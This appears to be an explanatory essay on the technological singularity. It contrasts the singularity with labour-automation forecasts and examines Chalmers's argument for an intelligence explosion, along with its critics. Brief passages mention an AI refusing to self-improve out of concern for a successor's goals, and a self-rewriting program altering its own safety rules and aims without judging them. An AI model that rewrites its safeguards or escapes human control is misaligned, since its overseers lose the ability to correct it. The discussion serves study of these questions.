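# The technological singularity as a forecast, and how it differs from forecasts of labour automation

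## What the singularity forecast and the automation forecast each say

The technological singularity is a predicted turning point at which machines begin to improve their own intelligence, each improvement speeds the next, and machines soon become far more intelligent than people. Forecasts of labour automation are narrower and concern which tasks and jobs machines will take over, how fast, and with what effect on employment, wages and output. People often confuse the two because both start from machines doing work that only people could do before, but checking them requires different evidence.

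| | Singularity forecast | Automation forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The intelligence of the most capable machines | The division of work between people and machines |
| Mechanism | AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which do the same in turn | Employers hand tasks to machines that do them well enough and more cheaply |
| Period | Anything from minutes to decades after machines match people | Usually years or decades, as firms adopt the technology |
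| Units | None that everyone accepts | Share of tasks or working hours, number of jobs, wages, output |

Estimates of how long the singularity would take differ widely. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers allowed decades for each step beyond human-level AI and called that conservative. According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a rise within minutes, hours or days as a "fast" takeoff and one within months or years as "moderate", and thinks it highly likely that the takeoff will be one or the other. Automation is usually slower, because employers have to buy the machines and rearrange the work around them.

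Automation could also advance far without a singularity. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) described two possible outcomes. If super-intelligent agents arrive, AI will grow so fast that it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. Quiggin found the limited outcome slightly more plausible, but thought nobody could yet tell which would happen.

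### The history of the word

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and a pioneer of computing, about the accelerating progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it could not continue. Ulam gave the subject one sentence, which does not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word.

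The British statistician Irving John Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation of the passage, like many others, ends just before this condition.

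Good also answered an objection that B. V. Bowden had made on British television in 1962. Bowden argued that building a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one at all, twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. On this view, the intelligence explosion, unlike ordinary automation, does not depend on machines becoming cheap enough to replace ordinary workers.

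The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to the arrival of minds greater than human. In a 2001 interview quoted in the SF Dictionary's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first speaking of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a short article in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole and predicted that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, traces the term as a whole to black holes. That origin fits Vinge's usage better than Ulam's, since "essential singularity" was already a term in complex analysis for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value.

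Ten years later, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, quoted Good at length and listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity; without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches. He also expected machines to replace "higher and higher level jobs", leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, and called this a symptom that the singularity was approaching.

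The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the term with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. Kurzweil estimated that, at the rate of progress in 2000, all the advances of the twentieth century would have taken about twenty years, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress. Unlike Good, who described machines surpassing people, Kurzweil predicted that people would merge with machines until no distinction between the two remained.

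### The three senses that Yudkowsky separated

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" covered several theories. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one, in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Yudkowsky associates one sense of "singularity", accelerating change, with Kurzweil. On this view, technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which let forecasters date new inventions fairly precisely.

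In Vinge's sense, the singularity is an event horizon, a limit to prediction. Once technology improves on human intelligence, on this view, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong version holds that nobody can predict anything about a world with minds smarter than ours. It rests on an analogy with chess, where you would have to play at the computer Deep Blue's level to know where it would move.

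Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky also holds it. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, which borrows from nuclear physics, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, a single initial advance would yield ten in all and the process would die out. If it were 1.1, the process would keep growing until it met some physical limit.

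Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other but the strong claims contradict each other. A reader who accepts "the singularity" as one package therefore accepts a contradiction. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecaster denies both that the period is unpredictable and that faster minds would speed progress up beyond the old trend.

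Chalmers defined the term a little differently, distinguishing three senses. In the loose sense, ever faster change has unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The core sense falls between these and means an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. From here on, "singularity" means such an explosion that carries machines far beyond human ability. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, even where the equations do.

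Researchers now call the feedback loop itself recursive self-improvement. The loop can be a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that it can also run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

### A quantity, its acceleration and a break in history

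Thorstad uses Eden, Steinhart and colleagues' (2012) three-part account, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, of what all these theories share. A singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

In Thorstad's account of the intelligence explosion, the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Its growth is both fast and sustained through many orders of magnitude. The break comes when machines are so much more intelligent than unmodified people that the machines control humanity's future.

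Other singularity forecasts concern different quantities. Eden's list includes computations per second for a fixed sum of money, the growth rate of the economy, total output of goods and services, and "energy rate density", a physical measure that the physicist Eric Chaisson applies to galaxies, living things and aeroplanes. These forecasts are very different, because computing can get cheaper for decades without any machine designing its successor, and an economy can grow faster for reasons that have little to do with the intelligence of any single system.

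The break in history is also a separate claim. Chaisson accepts the acceleration and even expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to rank that step above earlier leaps in complexity over the history of the cosmos. Eden at first took superintelligence as implied, and later wrote it into the definition.

An automation forecast requires much less than a singularity forecast. Suppose an economist predicts that machines will do 30 per cent of today's office work by 2035. That is a complete forecast, and it could come true even if growth stayed steady or slowed and historians saw no break between one era and another.

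### Tasks, jobs and occupations

The automation forecast is also ambiguous about what a machine takes over. A task is one piece of work with a result, such as entering an invoice into the accounts. A job is the set of tasks that one worker does for an employer. An occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as bookkeeper, nurse or machine-learning researcher. Automating a task means that a machine now does it, but this does not necessarily eliminate the job, because the employer may still pay someone to hold it.

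Suppose a firm has five bookkeepers who each work forty hours a week and spend sixteen of them entering invoices. Software then takes over the invoices, automating 40 per cent of the working hours, but nobody has lost a job yet. If the firm has no more work than before, the remaining 120 hours are enough for three people, and two jobs are at risk. If lower prices bring in two-thirds more business, there are again 200 hours to fill and all five stay. The outcome depends on how much more bookkeeping customers buy when it gets cheaper, which nobody can learn by studying the software.

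Economists use the term "task exposure" for the share of tasks that AI could do. A figure for task exposure is not a forecast of unemployment, and it does not show that anyone uses AI for those tasks. Jobs can also disappear without automation, when a firm closes or moves abroad.

The two forecasts overlap in AI research, which is itself an occupation made up of tasks. When an AI system takes over writing code at an AI company, that is ordinary automation. Whether it is also a step in an intelligence explosion depends on what the company gains from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that AI doing a growing share of research does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

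### Four tests of a coherent forecast

Yudkowsky also complained that many definitions of the singularity contain no argument. An old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined it as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. That definition picks out a date but gives no reason to expect anything. A forecast that events could confirm or refute has to pass four tests, which apply to forecasts of both automation and the singularity.

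A forecast needs a defined quantity. "Machine intelligence will explode" is hardly a forecast until somebody says what would count as twice as much intelligence. "AI will affect half of all jobs" has the same problem, because "affect" could mean anything from giving workers a spelling checker to laying them off.

Kurzweil has trouble making his growth claim consistent. His book describes technology as reaching the "knee of the curve", after which an exponential trend turns explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee, because it grows by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time, and where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil concedes that growth rates stay finite and that there is no mathematical rupture. In his view, the break exists only from the standpoint of people who have not enhanced themselves. This position is coherent but weaker than the talk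 of a knee suggests.

It also needs a mechanism that explains why the growth should happen and continue. "AI improves AI" is only a partial explanation because it doesn't specify what gets improved. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Training a new model takes far less time than building a factory, so the choice of loop changes the forecast. For automation, the mechanism has to include a reason for employers to adopt the machine, since technical ability alone doesn't put anyone out of a job.

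Finally, it must be possible for an observation to show the forecast wrong. A 1960 prediction about world population meets this condition. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted two millennia of population data to a curve of the form *N* ∝ 1/(*t\** − *t*), which goes to infinity as the time *t* approaches *t\**. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), they put *t\** at Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed and the population is still finite, so the prediction was wrong. Few forecasts of a technological singularity are as easy to check. For example, Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) describes a "soft takeoff" that lasts years and whose beginning and end people might dispute.

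But in 1993 Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity did not occur. Hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of ever more complex chips. Engineers would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up", and people would probably see the period as a golden age. Those machines could still take over a great deal of work, so an observer in that world might reject the singularity forecast and find the automation forecast correct.

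## The argument from human-level AI to superintelligence

In 2010, Chalmers argued against the kind of outcome Vinge had described, a golden age of powerful machines that never "wake up". Good had inferred the intelligence explosion from the ultraintelligent machine in a single step. Chalmers divided the reasoning into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name the premise that fails.

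The premises concern three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" one that outdoes every person. "AI++", or superintelligence, outdoes the cleverest person by at least as wide a margin as that person outdoes a mouse. Chalmers then makes three claims:

- Equivalence: people will build AI within centuries.
- Extension: AI+ will follow within decades of AI.
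- Amplification: AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.

Each claim holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems. Together, the claims imply superintelligence within centuries, give or take a century, though Chalmers thought the steps after AI might take only years.

He also judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine that acts superintelligently counts as superintelligent whether or not it is conscious. He does not count speed as intelligence, so a program is no more intelligent on a chip that runs it twice as fast.

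### Two arguments that people can build human-level AI

According to the emulation argument, the brain is a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws, and people will one day be able to simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. A simulation that behaves like a person meets the definition of AI, so there will be AI. People could build one without first having a theory of intelligence.

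Lucas, Penrose, Dreyfus and Searle all doubted that computers could think as people do, but Chalmers points out that his "AI" need not be an ordinary computer and need only behave intelligently. An opponent could block the argument only by holding that something non-physical helps to drive the brain and that nobody could emulate or build it. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for a dualism that strong.

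Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. According to the evolutionary argument, engineers should be able to do the same, and much faster, because they have foresight.

Both arguments drew criticism in 2012, when a journal symposium published 26 commentaries on the essay and a reply from Chalmers. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. In his reply, Chalmers allowed engineers until the end of this century to simulate individual brain cells and their connections, another century for whatever structure remained, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were rough guesses.

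Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a deeper problem with the evolutionary argument. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did evolve, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. Human existence is therefore weak evidence that the process is easy to repeat. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours and human observers would exist with or without them. The argument also faces a computational difficulty. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, Shulman and Bostrom estimate that computers would need more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law to match the computing done by evolution. That fits within Chalmers's "centuries" only if the pace lasts. Because of these doubts, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and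 relied mainly on the emulation argument to support the premise.

### Methods that engineers can extend

The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if engineers can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, AI+ follows almost by definition.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method does not produce greater intelligence. Chalmers gives human reproduction as an example. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because making an already accurate emulation of an average brain more accurate only gives a better copy of an average brain. Emulation could still help indirectly, since researchers could run emulated brains on fast hardware, put large groups of them to work on AI, or experiment with changes to them.

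Programmers can nearly always improve a program, a learning algorithm or a system of artificial evolution, in which programs vary and compete. The leading AI systems of 2026 were built with machine learning, a method that Chalmers expected people to be able to extend. People might also reach AI+ by enhancing their own brains with drugs, surgery or implants, but he expected biology to limit how much they could enhance them.

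An opponent could still reply that humans happen to be at the upper limit of intelligence, or at a local peak with no easy path upward, or that they can create intelligence only up to exactly their own level. Chalmers finds these claims implausible, and they require a remarkable coincidence.

*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes a different objection from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, that Chalmers confuses being intelligent at a task with being able to improve one's own intelligence at it. For example, AlphaZero became superb at chess and Go by playing against itself, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that it did so within a fixed learning framework designed by people. Walsh was objecting to Chalmers's remark about extending machine learning, but the objection has little force there because people can extend it. It matters much more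 for amplification, where the machines have to make the improvements themselves.

### From each machine to a better one

The case for amplification is a mathematical induction, which works like a row of dominoes. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or machine, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between the two is δ (delta). Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is the work of AIₙ and exceeds it by at least δ. The argument then runs:

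1. If AI+ exists, there is an AI₁.
2. Every AIₙ will create an AIₙ₊₁, unless a defeater stops it.
3. A long enough series of such systems reaches AI++.

The definitions guarantee that AI₁ exists, so the argument depends mostly on the second step. AI₀ built AI₁, which is more intelligent than AI₀. AI₁ should therefore be able to build something better than anything AI₀ could build, including AI₁ itself. The same reasoning then applies to AI₂, and so on.

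The third step has a difficulty, because an endless series of increases can still add up to a small total. Chalmers therefore treats δ as a ratio and sets superintelligence at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, 49 generations are enough, since 1.1 to the power of 49 is about 107. The process only has to work for one kind of machine, and for as many generations as the target requires. What "100 times as intelligent" would mean is a separate problem, and Chalmers concedes that a change of scale can make the argument fail.

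The series could also start with a system much less intelligent than a person, provided it could design a more intelligent system that could do the same. Chalmers mentions this possibility but thinks people are the clearest example of designers who can start the process.

### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defines a defeater as something that keeps a system from using an ability it has. If the term covered anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion that a singularity will happen unless there are defeaters would be trivially true. A nuclear war that destroys every laboratory is a defeater, because the engineers knew how to build a better machine and lost the chance. Diminishing returns don't count, because they limit the ability itself. If a machine cannot design a better successor, the amplification premise is false. Chalmers admits that the distinction is blurred for shortages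 of resources.

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages, and motivational ones, such as a ban or a lack of interest. He considers the latter more likely. Governments or companies might decide against building AI+. Ord lists milder restrictions on recursive self-improvement, including monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels. When Chalmers discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not block the technology, for fear that a foreign power would get it first.

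AI systems might also refuse to improve themselves. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report the legal scholar Peter Salib's argument that a system might see self-improvement as a risk to avoid, because it might be unable to control the goals of an improved successor. A believer in the singularity can reply that a single AI+ with a strong desire for better successors would be enough. Chalmers accepts this if that system comes first. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may already be able to stop it.

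The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested in the symposium that disease, environmental damage or weapons might destroy humanity before any singularity. Chalmers left that possibility open, since his conclusion applies only if there are no defeaters. This condition makes the argument easier to defend but weaker as a forecast. A century without superintelligence would not refute it if a ban had been in force, and using it to make a prediction requires an estimate of how likely defeaters are.

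### The proportionality thesis

The second step of the induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings at least an equal proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator can design a system at least 10 per cent more intelligent than any its creator could design.

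Chalmers describes what happens if this is false. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in intelligence in one generation leads to only a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If the first machine scores 100, its successors score 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9. Each machine is more intelligent than the one before, but none ever reaches 122, however long the series continues. Walsh likewise says that a system might improve itself infinitely many times and still have bounded intelligence.

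Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling. If each gain is 10 per cent divided by the generation number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total grows without limit. The induction would then succeed in principle, but too slowly to matter in practice, because a hundredfold increase would take about 60 billion billion generations, compared with 49 at a steady 10 per cent.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the problem of shrinking gains against Chalmers in the symposium. Chalmers replied that his definitions already exclude a series with shrinking gains, because each machine has to exceed its creator by at least δ. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether a series of machines that meets this condition will ever exist.

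The thesis fails immediately in one formal model. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks machines by which computable ordinals they know, ordinals being numbers that continue the count beyond infinity. A designer that knows its successor's whole code, and knows that the successor's mathematical beliefs are true, can work out an ordinal larger than any the successor knows. The successor therefore ranks as less intelligent. Two machines might escape this result by each writing part of the successor and keeping that part secret from the other. The proof shows that "smarter designers build smarter machines" is not a truth of logic, but it has limited relevance to real AI, because engineers who train a neural network don't have that kind of knowledge about it, and few people would accept knowledge of ordinals as a general measure of intelligence.

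### Turing and the average person

Chalmers supports the thesis with one example. He expects a 10 per cent gain to lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain even larger, and he points to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science. In Chalmers's view, Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, but his work led to the computer, while the average person's work led to nothing comparable.

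Thorstad objects that the example comes from a single, very favourable moment. Turing worked when computing had barely begun and the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. Sceptics can accept that small differences between designers had large effects then, but doubt that this will continue over many generations of machines. An observation from the 1930s or 1940s cannot settle whether it will.

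Thorstad also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Chalmers's thesis is about intelligence, but his example compares people's skill as designers. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design a computer. Restating the argument in terms of design ability alone does not help, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person may have been enormous. The distinction matters because if a skilled designer builds intelligent machines that cannot design, the process ends after one generation.

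In *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, Harris states that the argument works only if the thesis is true at all times. This is too strict, because Chalmers needs it to hold only for a limited number of steps and one class of machines. Even so, the Turing example is not evidence about any of those later steps. Thorstad's criticism leaves the thesis without support but does not show that it is false. To argue that it is false, he relies on separate reasons to expect growth to slow.

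### Chalmers's answer to the commentators

By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries held that a singularity was likely and about eleven more were sympathetic. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected the idea, though only three of those seven dealt with his premises in any detail. Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the argument's success depended largely on it.

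Some objections were easier to answer. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that people would need complete knowledge of themselves before they could design a mind greater than their own. Chalmers replied that emulation, machine learning and artificial evolution can all produce intelligence that their users do not fully understand. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation, which holds that no ordinary computer can create a machine of a more powerful computational class. But if people are computers of the ordinary class, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, so intelligence can vary greatly within that class. Nothing suggests that people are near the top of the range.

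The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting, since rising IQ scores and cultural progress would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, a rate that would add 90 points in 300 years. That might bring people to the level of AI+, but it would not put them as far above us as we are above mice. The time limits in the premises, though loose, make the conclusion stronger than Hanson allowed.

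McDermott doubted that any method for improving AI could be extended indefinitely. Chalmers agreed, but noted that the extension premise needs only one small step past the human level. After that, he expected more intelligent machines to find new methods. A designer who improves a machine little by little may get stuck on a local peak, but a more intelligent designer might see a better design some distance away and go directly to it. This hope is reasonable, but it assumes that more intelligent machines will be better at finding such designs, which is close to assuming the proportionality thesis.

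Chalmers's most useful reply does not depend on the thesis. If AI+ existed but nobody could find a much better algorithm, people could still run many copies of it at great speed. Chalmers thinks a system that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so hundreds of copies would each have to think roughly 158 million times as fast as a person.

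This fallback shifts the argument slightly from intelligence to speed, which Chalmers had said in 2010 were different things. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. Chalmers agreed with Hutter that the boundary is hard to draw and gave his own instant Manhattan Project as an example. He claimed only that such a system would bring "something quite close to a singularity", which seems fair, since the distinction might not matter much to anyone living alongside it.

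Chalmers also reported a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. If we trained a "superteacher" who teaches better than any existing teacher, the parody goes, the superteacher could train even better teachers, because training teachers is a kind of teaching. A "teaching explosion" would follow, which hardly anyone expects. Chalmers noted that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the human brain limits how much anyone can learn. A defender of Good can reply that engineers can redesign a machine, whereas teachers have to work with the brains their pupils have, but this claim about engineering needs its own evidence.

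### Later defences

In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) use data on progress in machine learning to argue that strong growth is plausible, and they build a mathematical model of the conditions for it. They also distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue has better support and is nearly as worrying for safety.

Thorstad objects to this kind of move. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an October 2025 interview on Into AI Safety, he described the weak hypothesis as one in which AI keeps improving until it reaches general intelligence, but growth need not accelerate and machines need not go far beyond people. He called it "an entirely different claim". He is right about this as it applies to Chalmers's argument, because a forecast that stops near the human level does not include amplification. The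 weaker claim could still matter, and Kirk-Giannini and Davidson may still be right about safety.

Much of the later argument depends on copying. In an online discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented AI researcher. A company that keeps hiring eventually has to accept weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the original. Kirk-Giannini therefore expects research effort to grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies. A critic answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement between people. Both agreed that a few copies would help, but they disagreed about how much the thousandth would add.

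This proportionality differs from Chalmers's because it links the amount of research to the number of researchers and holds each researcher's intelligence fixed. Similarly, Ord observes that some recent economic models of recursive self-improvement assume AI that does research as well as a person and then let its efficiency grow. He calls the result a "labour explosion". He thinks it may be a useful lower bound, since the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent, but says that nobody using this approach has yet modelled an intelligence explosion itself.

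### What follows if the premises hold

If all of Chalmers's premises are true and no defeater intervenes, machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice will exist within a few centuries. The induction alone gives no date for this, because its steps are generations, not years. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at a month each, or 245 years at five years each. To justify "within decades", Chalmers adds a separate assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Even then, AI+ may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or for someone to build a chip factory.

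A machine that is very good at designing machines may be less capable at other things, a problem Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Programming ability might explode without a similar rise in the ability to solve social problems or make peace. Chalmers expects enough abilities to rise together to make the explosion interesting, but considers the extent of this an open question.

None of the premises concerns jobs, wages or the price of machines. For machines to replace a great many workers, they would have to be cheap, and at most one of the premises, equivalence, would have to be true.

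## Whether machines must reflect on themselves as people do

Chalmers's argument requires machines that can design better machines, but they need not know anything about themselves. People who set out to improve usually reflect by noticing a weakness, looking for its cause and deciding whether it is worth fixing. A machine may not have to do the same. "Reflectivity" can mean three different abilities, and a machine could have one without the others.

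One kind of self-reflection is self-report, the ability to describe one's own internal states. A hungry person knows they are hungry without observing themselves, while other people have to infer it from the person's face, words or a medical measurement. Philosophers call this advantage "privileged access", and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger to explain what it would mean for an AI system to have it.

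Self-understanding means knowing one's own design well enough to improve it. People have very little of this. Nobody can inspect the wiring of their own brain, and people reasoned well for thousands of years before anyone knew that brains contain nerve cells.

People can also judge their own aims. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other creatures in having second-order desires, or desires about their own desires. An addict who craves a drug but wishes not to act on the craving has such a desire.

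An intelligence explosion requires a person or machine that knows enough about building AI systems to make the next one better. It does not require a machine to report on itself or judge its aims. The designer need not understand itself, since a machine could design a successor of a completely different kind. Self-reports might help engineers find faults, but so do ordinary tests. A machine could also pursue higher test scores for as long as its owners ran it, without judging whether the scores were worth having. The ability to judge its aims would matter more for what the explosion led to and whether the machine chose to stop.

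Chalmers mentions two processes that improve intelligence without a human-like mind. One is evolution, which produced more intelligent animals from less intelligent ones, though only indirectly, through variation and selection. The other is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Chalmers admits that reaching human-level AI this way faces large practical obstacles.

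### A formal threshold for self-improvement

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that self-improvement can compound only in a system that represents and simulates itself. Otherwise, they expect errors to build up and progress to stall. Their argument is a mathematical version of an idea similar to Aleksander's earlier claim that designers need complete knowledge of themselves.

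The paper starts from von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on machines that build machines. Von Neumann thought that a machine below some level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while one above it can build machines as complex as itself or more complex. In his design, a self-copying machine carries a blueprint of itself. It copies the blueprint, then follows it to build the new machine, and attaches the copy to that machine.

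Programs can do something similar. A "quine" is a program that prints its own source code. More generally, a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can obtain its own complete code and compute with it. Zhang and colleagues use this to describe a program that improves itself in three steps:

1. It simulates its own code for a limited number of steps.
2. An evaluator grades the result.
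3. A modifier edits the code and outputs the next program, which starts again.

The equation for this program is weaker than the description of it. Under the equation, the program computes the same function as its edited version, so the edit improves nothing. This is easy to fix, because a standard variant of Kleene's theorem gives a program that outputs an edited copy of itself.

The threshold is a conjecture that, in the formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if the first program in the series has this introspective structure. Part of the conjecture is supported by a theorem about a finite program that can make any edit to any part of its own code and can still do so afterwards. Such a program can also make the empty edit, which means writing out its whole code unchanged. But no finite text can contain a full copy of itself plus anything else, so the program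 has to store a shorter description and rebuild the code from it. It therefore needs a working body, a description of that body and an interpreter that expands the description.

The theorem assumes that nobody supplies the program with its own code and that the program computes its own edits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a system given its own code needs no reflective structure, but they don't count such a system as autonomous.

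This exception covers the most likely route to an intelligence explosion. AI companies store their models' code and weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, as computer files. An AI agent with access can read the code as a human engineer would, and for an explosion it makes no difference whether the description is inside the program or in a separate file. The agent needs to be able to make a long series of useful edits, not every possible edit. A one-line quine contains a description of itself without understanding anything, so the structure in the theorem has little to do with human reflection.

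The paper also proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible edit to such a program, whether it is an improvement. Engineers have the same problem with ordinary software and rely on tests. The paper's other result is that a program that can rewrite all its code can also rewrite any safety rule stored there, so a machine could change its aims without ever having judged them.

A review of earlier studies found that language models, the AI systems that produce text, can roughly predict which questions they can answer, but they predict their own behaviour poorly and are unreliable at finding their own errors. When they revise their answers without outside feedback, the gains stop after a few rounds and the answers sometimes get worse. Zhang and colleagues call this "quasi-introspection" and conclude that nobody has shown a current model to be above the threshold.

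These findings are consistent with the threshold, but a simpler explanation is that a system without reliable feedback cannot tell which changes help, however well it represents itself. AI research provides a lot of outside feedback, because researchers can test whether a new model scores higher than the old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems in the review, rewrites its own code and depends on such benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues count that dependence as a limitation, but an intelligence explosion could use the same benchmarks.

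### Gödel's theorem, embodied skill and the Chinese room

Older objections hold that machines cannot have the kind of mind that people have. Even if one of these objections is right, it matters for the singularity only if it means that machines cannot outperform people, and not just that they cannot understand what they are doing.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argue from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The theorem applies to any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving theorems that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. For every such set, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. In outline, the argument runs:

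1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning follows such a set of rules, F.
2. There is then a true statement, G, that F cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The weak point is the third step. To see that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Without that knowledge, anyone can prove only that G is true *if* F is consistent, which F can also prove. A set of rules that captured all of a person's reasoning would be enormously complicated, and people sometimes contradict themselves, so they cannot guarantee that the rules are consistent.

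If the argument were sound, it would limit what ordinary computers can do and not just what they understand. But the limit would be narrow, because the argument shows only that each machine would miss some statements. AI systems have already solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The argument also would not rule out other kinds of machine. Penrose attributes human insight to quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but Chalmers notes that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system. Engineers might therefore build a machine that uses the same processes.

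The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that skilled people respond to a situation as a whole instead of consulting a list of rules, as experienced drivers do when they brake. They can do this because they have bodies, long practice and a sense of what matters. Dreyfus concluded that programs built from explicit rules would never match this skill. This was a strong criticism of the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, much of which consisted of such rules. But Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of machine, one that works below the level of symbols as neural networks do, and the leading AI systems are now neural networks.

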